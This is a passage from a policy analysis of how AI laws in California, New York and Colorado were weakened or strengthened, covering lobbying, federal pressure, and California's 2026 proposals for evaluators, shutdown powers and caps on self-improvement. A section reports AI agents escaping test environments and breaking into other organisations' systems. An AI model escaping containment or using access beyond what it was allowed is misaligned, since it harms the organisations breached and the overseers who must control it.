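OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final RAISE Act, according to Andrews. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, preferred a national standard but called the combination of the two state laws "a big step in the right direction". The companies accepted New York's extra duties even though these made the two laws less alike, which suggests they cared more about avoiding a release ban and large fines than about identical rules. They may also have thought the remaining differences were minor.

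OpenAI had also asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state law if they followed federal or international frameworks. Both states adopted a small part of this idea, letting developers meet the incident-reporting duty through federal rules if a state office decides those rules are at least as strict. The clause fits OpenAI's request, so a link is plausible, but companies must still follow the rest of each law.

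### Who lobbied in New York, and what the redraft added

AI companies and start-ups urged New York to bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, according to Axios. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in the state. The group claimed in online advertisements and text messages that the bill would destroy jobs and stifle innovation. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists while negotiating the amendment.

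The local industry group, Tech:NYC, had also lobbied against the bill, but it reportedly wanted smaller changes than Hochul proposed. Sources told Lapowsky that the group indicated during negotiations that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, but the redraft did not reflect those preferences. This is one side's account, since the sources wanted a stronger bill and Tech:NYC declined to comment.

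If the account is right, Hochul was not simply carrying out the local industry's requests, since she replaced even passages that it preferred. A wish to match California explains the redraft better. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that lawmakers had failed to talk her office out of using California's law as the model. Fear of Leading the Future is a weaker explanation. One source's "gut reaction" was that the group had scared her, but the source offered no evidence, and her spokesperson denied that campaign donations affect government decisions.

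Hochul gave another reason in her signing memo, writing that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a fair criticism of terms such as "unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards", which the June bill did not define. But lawmakers could have defined these terms instead of deleting them, and vagueness doesn't explain why the maximum fines fell by 90%.

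The desire for matching state rules is a documented cause of the RAISE Act's rewrite. The case for matching rules was partly about competitiveness, because supporters said a patchwork of state laws would hold back American companies. Broader worries about competitiveness are only a plausible cause, because Hochul did not mention foreign rivals or companies leaving New York in her quoted reasons.

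### Whether disclosure is a sound first step

The best argument for these laws is that voluntary safety policies were uneven and a company could abandon them without breaking the law. Now a large developer has to publish a policy, explain any important change to it and follow it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the California committee, described this as the basis of SB 53, saying that developers define their own protocols and publish them, "and then they will have to follow them".

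A detailed technical standard written in 2025 might also have required the wrong tests. Disclosure lets lawmakers compare what companies do and see which methods find dangerous abilities. Incident reports can reveal problems that tests missed. Woodside called this "evidence-generating policy", though it works only if lawmakers act on what they learn. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Andrews that the laws should be "the starting point".

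The objection to disclosure is that it does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. If tests showed that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the June version of the RAISE Act would have barred the developer from releasing it while the risk remained unreasonable. Under the amended law, the developer can summarise the test results, describe its safeguards and release the model, provided that its own framework allows the release.

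If the framework forbids the release, going ahead would break the law, but the developer can change the framework first. Under the New York State Senate text, the developer has 30 days to publish a major change and the reason for it, so the public might learn of the change only after the model was on sale. Customers, journalists and investors could still put pressure on the company, but too late for a model that people had already downloaded.

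The lack of audits makes the disclosures less reliable. Both states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but officials need a way to find them. An honest developer can also miss a danger that an outsider would notice. The working group wanted independent assessment for this reason, but the final laws only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. California dropped both compulsory audits and early warnings such as reports of stolen model weights, which also reduced the evidence that disclosure was supposed to produce.

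New York's June bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if the developer had disclosed that risk accurately. Developers would still have judged the risk first, and the bill required no audit to check their judgement. New York's new office can consider asking for more reports, but its rulemaking power does not clearly extend to restoring the ban.

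## Colorado's repeal and federal pressure on state laws

Colorado went further than California or New York in one respect, by enacting a duty to prevent harm as well as duties to disclose. It repealed the duty to prevent harm without ever enforcing it. Under the replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, companies no longer have to check automated decision tools for bias, but rejected applicants keep most of their rights under the 2024 act. Competitiveness arguments are a documented cause of some of these changes. The Trump administration also attacked the 2024 act, but by then Colorado's leaders had been promising to change it for almost two years.

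### What the 2024 act required

The act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It required developers of these systems and the organisations using them, called deployers, to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful unequal effects as well as unequal treatment. A hiring tool that marked applicants down for gaps in employment could therefore have counted as discriminatory if it disadvantaged women, even unintentionally.

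The act also required deployers to have a risk-management programme and to complete an impact assessment for each system. They had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change. It had to analyse whether the system posed a risk of discrimination and what the deployer had done about it. A developer or deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general. If a company took all the steps in the act, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

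Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments if they used a system as its developer intended and did not train it on their own data. They still had to tell people about the system before it affected a decision, explain unfavourable results, let people correct wrong data and offer an appeal.

Not every company opposed the act. Workday, which makes software for managing staff, congratulated the governor on it, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the newspaper that the bill originated in model legislation written by an HR technology company. He considered the bill's enforcement provisions very weak and its small-business exemption far too broad.

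### The governor's reservations

Colorado's AI bill passed the House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto, arguing that the bill could stifle innovation and that nobody had first checked for gaps in existing law. The Colorado Technology Association objected that applicants could not tell whether an algorithm had discriminated against them, so they might appeal against any decision they disliked.

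Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 but told lawmakers he was worried about its effect on an industry important to the state. He also thought a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. He urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" the act before it took effect, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that he wanted a final version that "does not hamper development and expansion of new technologies in Colorado". The R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, which opposed the act, described his statement as reading more like a veto notice.

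The February 2026 start date made it easier for Polis to sign a bill he disliked, because lawmakers had time to change it. It also gave opponents almost two years to lobby before the act was due to take effect.

In June 2024 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, publicly promised to revise the law. They said local businesses had warned of high costs, job losses and difficulty raising capital. They wanted the law to cover fewer systems, shift duties from small users of AI to developers, and have the attorney general investigate suspected violations instead of receiving reports in advance. They also wanted people to take complaints to the attorney general rather than appeal to the company.

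That December, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce set out their requests in a draft, *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024). The table compares some of the business groups' requests with the 2026 law.

| Request in December 2024 | Result in the 2026 law |
|---|---|
| Define discrimination as existing law does | Existing discrimination law applies, with no separate definition |
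| No duty to report one's own discrimination | No such duty |
| 90 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue | 60 days in most cases, until 2030 |
| Start in February 2027 | Starts in January 2027 |
| No more than one impact assessment a year | No impact assessments |
| Complaints to the attorney general instead of appeals to the company | Human review by the company remains |

The business groups got most of what they wanted on enforcement but lost on appeals. Their draft would have kept looser versions of the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, but the 2026 law dropped all three.

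### Two failed revisions and a delay

Rodriguez introduced a revision in the 2025 session and abandoned it in May, when he could not get enough agreement. Polis called lawmakers back in August, mainly to deal with the state budget, and they tried again to revise the law. TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), a letter to state policymakers, asked for a pause and targeted changes so that Colorado could keep its "leadership in innovation". *A Call to Strengthen Colorado’s AI Leadership in the Special Session* (2025), from the advocacy group TechEquity Action, instead called for stronger protection and cited older people's fears that insurers' algorithms would deny them care. Neither Colorado law does much to address that fear, because both treat insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's separate rules on insurance algorithms.

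The August talks broke down over how much liability developers should share with their customers. An update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (Werner, 2024) reports that lawmakers settled for the delay to 30 June 2026 and left the act otherwise largely intact. Competitiveness is a plausible cause of the delay, but lawmakers' failure to agree on a replacement explains it more directly.

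Local governments objected too. Complete Colorado (2026) reported in January on a letter warning of implementation costs at a time of "serious budget constraints", and named the mayors Coffman, Johnston and Mobolade among the act's critics. A city that uses AI to decide who receives a service would have been a deployer, so its complaint was about public spending, not losing business to another state. In March a working group that Polis had convened proposed replacing the act with a narrower law on automated decisions.

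### The xAI lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court to block the act, partly on free-speech grounds. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. This was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

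The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection in two ways. The act required companies to prevent unintentional unequal effects on groups defined by characteristics such as race and sex, which in the department's view forced them to discriminate. It also exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. One of the department's lawyers added that "America's success in the AI race" depended on removing barriers to innovation, but the constitutional claim did not rely on this competitiveness argument.

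Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement while the case was pending. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the court's 27 April order protected companies from investigation and penalties for violations up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI until 28 days after the state adopted final rules, under either the 2024 act or a replacement, to make that request.

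The replacement law takes effect, and repeals the old one, on 1 January 2027, but it does not change the old law's start date of 30 June 2026. For the six months in between, the court's order seems to have been the main thing that kept the old duties from being enforceable.

The order may also have affected the negotiations. Before it, companies knew that the 2024 act would start to apply to them in June if lawmakers failed to agree. Afterwards they had less to fear from a failure, so the act's supporters had less leverage. But lawmakers introduced the replacement bill only four days later, which left little time for the order to change the bill's contents.

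### The two Colorado laws compared

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), passed with broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The table compares it with the 2024 act. The last column does not reflect the new start date, which also postponed the duties the new law kept.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 law | Change |
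|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers take reasonable care | No separate duty | Removed |
| Risk-management programme | Required for most deployers | None | Removed |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after substantial changes | None | Removed |
| Discovered discrimination | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No report | Removed |
| Telling people they are talking to an AI system | Required unless obvious | Not in this law | Removed |
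| Developer's information for customers | Includes tests and measures against discrimination | Uses, training data categories, limits and instructions | Weakened |
| Notice before a decision | Given directly to each person where possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough | Weakened |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, the AI's role, and the data used | The decision and the AI's role; details of the data on request | Weakened |
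| Deadline for the explanation | None stated | 30 days | Strengthened |
| Correcting wrong personal data | Required | Required | Kept |
| When a person can get human review | If technically feasible, with an exception for urgent cases | If "commercially reasonable" | Weakened |
| Quality of human review | Not defined | A trained reviewer who can overturn the decision | Strengthened |
| Liability between developer and deployer | No terms | Courts divide fault between them | Strengthened |
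| Chance to fix a violation | A defence for companies that find and fix it themselves and follow a recognised risk framework | 60 days after a warning, except for knowing or repeated violations | Weakened |

Suppose an employer uses a tool that ranks older applicants lower. The 2024 act would have required the employer to check for this problem when it started using the tool and every year afterwards, but the 2026 law doesn't. A rejected applicant can learn that a tool was involved, ask what kinds of data it used and request a human review. But the applicant sees only their own result, and age bias usually becomes visible only when someone compares many results.

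The new definition of human review improves on the old act, which had none. The reviewer must consider the relevant evidence and may not simply defer to the system's output. The weak point is the phrase "commercially reasonable". An employer that rejects 10,000 applicants could argue that it can't afford to review every rejection, and the attorney general's rules will have to establish when that excuse is valid.

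The liability terms are the most useful addition for someone who sues under existing discrimination law. A developer can be liable if a customer used its tool as intended and the tool materially influenced an unlawful decision. Vendors and customers also can't use contracts to shift liability for their own discrimination to each other. Holland & Knight (2026) told companies to review their AI contracts immediately because of this clause. However, the law doesn't create a new right to sue, and a developer is generally not liable when a customer uses its tool in a way the developer did not intend.

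Legal services are also no longer on the list of sensitive decisions. Hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law HIPAA are now exempt from most duties, except when they make employment decisions. The 2024 act had exempted them only for certain recommendations that were not high-risk and that a health-care provider had to act on. Lawmakers gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

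### How much of the rewrite competitiveness explains

Competitiveness arguments have a documented link to the end of mandatory reporting to the attorney general. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised that change in 2024 to protect local companies from costs they said would limit growth and investment, and the 2026 text makes it. They kept other promises less fully, since small companies that use AI still have to provide notices and explanations, and people can still ask the company itself for a review.

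The removal of the duty of care is harder to explain, because it went beyond both the 2024 promises and the business groups' draft. The change also eliminated the two features that the Justice Department had attacked, the responsibility for unintended effects and the diversity exemption. Squire Patton Boggs wrote that pressure from the Trump administration partly drove the effort to replace the act. The working group had proposed a narrower law before xAI sued, so the lawsuit can't have started the rewrite, though the previous December's executive order might have influenced the group. Federal pressure and competitiveness are both plausible causes of the duty's removal, but neither is documented.

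The lawsuit may not be over. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended as the state prepared for a 26 October hearing on its draft rules. xAI would need to amend its complaint to challenge the new law, because the clauses the Justice Department attacked are gone.

### Virginia and Texas

Two other states moved away from Colorado's approach before the executive order. One was Virginia, where the legislature passed HB 2094, which, like Colorado's law, would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025 on competitiveness grounds, arguing that it would discourage new jobs and investment and would be especially hard on start-ups without large legal departments.

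In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione's first bill contained a duty of care and impact assessments similar to Colorado's. In March 2025 he replaced it with a much narrower bill, HB 149, which became law that June. It bans companies from developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. An employer whose tool accidentally favours younger applicants would not break this law. The law also lets companies test AI systems under relaxed rules. Texas politicians wanted to attract AI companies, so competitiveness is a plausible reason he narrowed the bill.

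Connecticut's 2024 bill, which influenced Colorado's, had already failed after the state's Democratic governor threatened to veto it, according to The Colorado Sun. Governors of both parties had resisted these duties without any federal lawsuit. The EU later postponed similar duties for high-risk systems. Colorado might well have repealed its duty of care even if the federal government had not acted.

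### The moratorium and the executive order

The first serious federal attempt to stop state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters again cited the patchwork of state laws and the race with China. Senators tried to save the moratorium by linking it to federal broadband money, but governors and state lawmakers from both parties objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

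After Congress also declined to add a ban on state AI laws to a defence bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. This one instead threatened states by creating a Justice Department task force to sue them and telling the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also asked two other agencies to consider whether federal rules could override state ones, and the president's advisers to draft a law for Congress. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 act in particular.

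The Commerce Department's list was due in March 2026 but was still unpublished in late April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). The administration published its legislative framework in March, and Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* presents the framework and the intervention in Colorado as parts of the same campaign. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal aimed at state AI laws still cited the Colorado act in July, although lawmakers had replaced it two months earlier.

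The table separates the threats from the results up to early December 2026.

| Federal measure | What it threatened | What it demonstrably changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Most state AI laws would be unenforceable | Nothing, because the Senate removed it |
| Lawsuits by the task force | Courts would strike down state laws | The Justice Department joined the case in which Colorado suspended enforcement |
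| Withholding broadband money | States with "onerous" AI laws would lose funds | No documented change to the Colorado, California or New York laws |
| Legislative framework | Congress would override state laws | No federal law |

Even in Colorado, federal pressure only partly explains the suspension. xAI had sued before the Justice Department got involved, and Weiser, who was already committed to changing the act, might have agreed to wait anyway.

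The threats may also have discouraged lawmakers from introducing some bills, but states kept legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the executive order. A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 requires employers to disclose whether AI was involved in mass layoffs, according to Mills. Minnesota banned tools that generate fake nude images of people. xAI sued there too, but in September a judge refused to block the law, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge relied mainly on the company's delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm, so the ruling offers little guidance on whether other state AI laws are constitutional.

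### Campaign money, the midterms and the new bills in Congress

AI companies and investors also tried to influence which lawmakers were elected. Leading the Future, the group that had opposed the RAISE Act, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta created separate groups to influence state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

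This spending gives lawmakers a reason to avoid strict bills, but there is no documented case of it changing a clause in the Colorado laws. It also failed to produce the Congress its donors wanted. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

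By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
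| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for harm to third parties from models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from the 2025 moratorium. But none of them is law, and President Trump, whose administration sued to stop Colorado's act, would have to sign any bill unless Congress overrode his veto. They also target the developers of the most capable models, so they would not restore employers' duty to check their hiring software for bias, which Colorado repealed.

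## Why California proposed stricter rules again in 2026

California is the clearest case so far of a government returning to AI rules it had rejected. In September 2026, four months after Colorado repealed its duty of care, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to study several measures from SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed in 2024. In December, lawmakers introduced bills that would go further than SB 1047. None of the new duties for developers is law yet.

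### The incidents and the September order

In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes a series of such incidents that year involving all the leading AI companies, and calls them the first real-world cases of "bounded" loss of control, meaning that people could still contain the damage. All of the incidents began with models that companies were running internally, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

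In early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

Newsom responded on 18 September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He cited the break-ins, some of which had gone undetected for months, and apparent attempts to use AI to make bioweapons. He gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise him on whether at least four changes to the law were feasible and likely to work:

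- independent evaluators working inside the labs of large frontier developers
- independent verification of the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies already file
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which outsiders would check regularly
- a wider definition of the incidents companies must report, to cover the recent losses of control

The fourth item points to a weakness in SB 53. Lawmakers had chosen disclosure partly because they lacked evidence about AI risks, yet the law's definition of an incident apparently did not cover at least some of the year's most important incidents. By November, *Trust but Verify* described once-hypothetical risks as "serious, documented concerns", but some of that documentation seems to have come from outside SB 53's reporting system.

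### How the recommendations compare with SB 1047

The agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. Its four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The table compares the main recommendations, as the governor's office summarised them, with SB 1047.

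| Recommendation, November 2026 | Closest provision in SB 1047 | What happened to that provision |
|---|---|---|
| The state sets minimum safety standards | A new state division would issue standards | Weakened in August 2024 to guidance from an existing agency |
| Independent testing throughout training, development and deployment | Outside audits | In the final bill, but only once a year |
| Companies report more kinds of incident | Reports within 72 hours | In the final bill |
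| Companies prepare verified plans for shutting down their models | Ability to shut a model down | In the final bill, for models the developer controls |
| The state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction | The bill never let officials order a shutdown themselves |
| The state can cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI | None | Never in the bill |

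The last recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom had not listed it in September. That autumn, evidence emerged of how much research the companies were handing over to AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from less than 1% in February. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that such figures from Anthropic and OpenAI had sharpened fears of an imminent catastrophe, and that some people expected full self-improvement as early as the next summer. The proposed cap therefore looks more like a response to the speed of AI research than to the break-ins.

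The state's summary does not mention SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, though a minimum standard could have the same effect. The recommendations would also change which companies have the most extensive duties. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, welcomed the idea of classifying a company as a large frontier developer if it spends heavily on AI research, whatever its revenue.

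A harder problem is who chooses and pays the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called the report "excellent" but noted that it left this to the legislature. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as people who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them. An evaluator who needs the next contract from the same lab has a reason to be lenient, so independent testing could fail if lawmakers get this wrong.

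The 2026 recommendations went much further than the June 2025 expert report behind SB 53. According to Slashdot's *California AI policy report warns of irreversible harms*, the 2025 report avoided the question of a shutdown mechanism. But Newsom had chosen different advisers for the 2026 report and asked them about specific strict measures, so the difference between the reports is only weak evidence that expert opinion had changed.

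### What is law and what is only proposed

Newsom had signed two related bills shortly before issuing his order. SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which state-approved independent verification organisations assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The table shows where each measure stood in early December.

| Measure | Status | What developers must do |
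|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Publish safety information, report incidents and, if large, follow their own frameworks |
| SB 813 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nothing, because taking part is voluntary |
| AB 1405 | Signed | The standards apply to auditors |
| September executive order | In effect | Nothing; it directs state agencies |
| November recommendations | Advice | Nothing |
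| Second executive order | Newsom announced on 1 December that he planned to issue it the following week | Nothing; it would help agencies prepare for new laws |
| AB 1 and SB 27 | Introduced on 7 December | Nothing unless they become law |

The September order gave the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations. A law passed early in 2027 could therefore require independent testing before the state had approved anyone to do it. The Assembly had worried about a similar shortage of auditors when it considered SB 53.

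AB 1's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the committee that added those audits. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), her bill would amend SB 53 to put evaluators inside the labs, allow emergency shutdowns and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. It would also lower the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, the figure the EU uses for systemic risk. The Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author, which improves the bill's chances.

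SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, is more drastic. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs could use for recursive self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limit every quarter. The labs would also have to submit independently verified safety reports every month. Mowshowitz adds that the bill would require minimum spending on safety and make labs wait before using a new model for AI research. Another bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

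Attorney General Rob Bonta is co-sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, will decide whether to sign them. Becerra called the November report "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to move quickly on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority", according to the governor's office's *What they are saying* (2026). That list leaves out the cap on self-improvement. He said he would "calibrate further" as the evidence required, so he may still support a cap, but he has not clearly promised one.

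Newsom wanted a special session so that new laws could take effect immediately. Because a new legislature is sworn in on 7 December, the decision whether to call one will probably fall to Becerra, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). The ordinary session begins in earnest on 4 January.

### How companies and critics responded

Several employees of AI companies spoke in favour of the December bills. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supported both AB 1 and SB 27, based on what he had heard about them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the bills urgent and hoped Google would support them, which suggests it had not yet done so. These were personal views, so they don't show whether the companies will lobby against the bills.

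The governor's office selected the praise it published on 19 November, so that praise is even less representative. But one of the supporters it quoted, Andrew Freedman, expected disputes over costs, timing and the powers of the states and the federal government.

President Trump was the most prominent person still using the competitiveness argument. Kuang reports that he wanted to speed up AI development because of competition from China and called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". Mowshowitz expected another objection, that the new rules would protect the largest labs from smaller competitors, and replied that the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier labs. This reply is especially good for SB 27, since limiting the five fastest labs would make it easier for a sixth to catch up.

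Newsom's September order repeated the count of leading Californian AI companies from his 2024 veto message, but he now argued that the state's laws had proved growth and innovation "fully compatible" with regulation. SB 53 was too little evidence for that claim. It had been in effect for less than nine months and mostly required disclosure, so it could not show how companies would respond to shutdown orders or limits on research.

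The argument about China applies more strongly to SB 27 than it did to SB 1047. Opponents of SB 1047 said it would slow American developers as a side effect, but SB 27 is intended to slow them. California cannot impose the same limit on a lab that operates only in China. Supporters have to argue that self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify the risk of losing some of America's lead, or that the federal government could later negotiate limits with China.

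Competition between American companies, however, is an argument for the bill. Pistillo and colleagues explain that as AI takes over more research, each remaining human check becomes a bottleneck, and removing it gives a company a larger advantage. A company that keeps the checks could fall permanently behind. Hashim and colleagues quote a New York Times article reporting that Amodei rejected suggestions from staff that Anthropic stop training better models even if its competitors carried on. If a limit applied to all the leading labs, each would lose less ground to the others by slowing down.

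Relocation could also become a more serious issue if a rule covers companies based on where they do research rather than where they sell. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described a ballot proposal from January that would have covered companies doing substantial AI research in California. A lab could have escaped those rules by moving enough of its research to another state. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by also covering any lab that sells its models in California.

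### Testing the explanations

The incidents are a documented cause of the September order, because Newsom cited them and asked for a definition that would cover them. British ministers sought new powers over AI companies in October, after the same incidents, and they had no American election to consider, which supports this explanation.

But some of the ideas predated the incidents. The January ballot proposal already included a state AI commission that could issue emergency orders and delay increases in AI capabilities. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had analysed SB 813 by July, before Newsom took up the issue. The break-ins seem to have persuaded a reluctant governor to adopt proposals that others had been developing for months.

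Public opinion is harder to separate from the incidents, since they caused much of the alarm. Kuang writes that Newsom changed his position in response to growing public concern, and Newsom's order mentions that "many Americans" wanted the industry to slow down. Public pressure was therefore part of his stated case, but he may not have acted on it without the break-ins.

Newsom also blamed the lack of federal action. This explains why he turned to state law, but not why he changed his mind, because Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by 2024 either. At most, two more years of inaction made it harder to defend waiting for a federal law.

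Newsom's electoral ambitions are a plausible reason for the stricter proposals. He was widely seen as a possible presidential candidate, and he released the recommendations in Washington, D.C., according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In his announcement, he attacked Trump for leaving regulation to the companies. But his ambitions alone would not explain why Becerra, Bonta and leading legislators also supported tighter rules. Nor do they explain why he saw strict rules as a political advantage in 2026 after vetoing them in 2024, unless voters had become more worried in the meantime.

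The timing also made it easier for Newsom to support strict rules. In 2024 he had to sign or veto a finished bill and answer for its effects on California's companies. In November 2026 he could recommend shutdown powers and research limits knowing that Becerra would almost certainly have to decide on the final text.

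## Which provisions were weakened, kept or strengthened

Six texts went through enough drafts or amendments to compare. Each column in the table shows changes from the earlier version named in its heading. The second word in a cell is a grade for the link to competitiveness. Cells marked "kept" or "strengthened" have no grade, because competitiveness arguments are arguments for looser rules. "Mixed" means lawmakers tightened some clauses of that type and loosened others, and a dash means there is no clear pair of clauses to compare.

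| Provision type | EU general-purpose models, June 2023 to 2024 | EU high-risk systems, 2024 to 2026 | SB 1047, February to August 2024 | SB 53, July to September 2025 | RAISE Act, June 2025 to March 2026 | Colorado, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Weakened, plausible | Weakened, plausible | Weakened, plausible | Weakened, plausible | Weakened, plausible | Weakened, plausible |
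| Duties to act safely | Weakened, plausible | Postponed, plausible | Mixed, plausible | Kept | Weakened, plausible | Removed, plausible |
| Testing and outside audit | Removed, plausible | Postponed, plausible | Strengthened | Removed, plausible | – | Removed, plausible |
| Incident reporting | Strengthened | – | Kept | Weakened, plausible | Mixed, plausible | Removed, documented |
| Liability and penalties | Strengthened | Weakened, plausible | Weakened, plausible | Weakened, plausible | Weakened, plausible | Mixed, plausible |
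| Power to stop a model | – | – | Mixed, plausible | – | Removed, plausible | – |
| Enforcing body | – | Strengthened | Weakened, plausible | Weakened, plausible | Strengthened | Kept |

Britain has no column because its government never published a bill. The testing duty it planned would count as "removed, documented". The SB 1047 column covers only changes made before the veto, which blocked the whole bill.

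Lawmakers loosened the rules in 23 of the 35 labelled cells and tightened them in five. The changes were less one-sided than they look here, because several columns start from a strict draft rather than the law then in force.

### Four patterns and their exceptions

The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million in both state frontier laws, and New York dropped its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 1047 contained a similar ban, but the bill was vetoed. The EU, by contrast, raised its maximum fine for model developers, and the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model. One possible reason is that a governor can reject a whole bill alone, while nobody in Brussels has that power.

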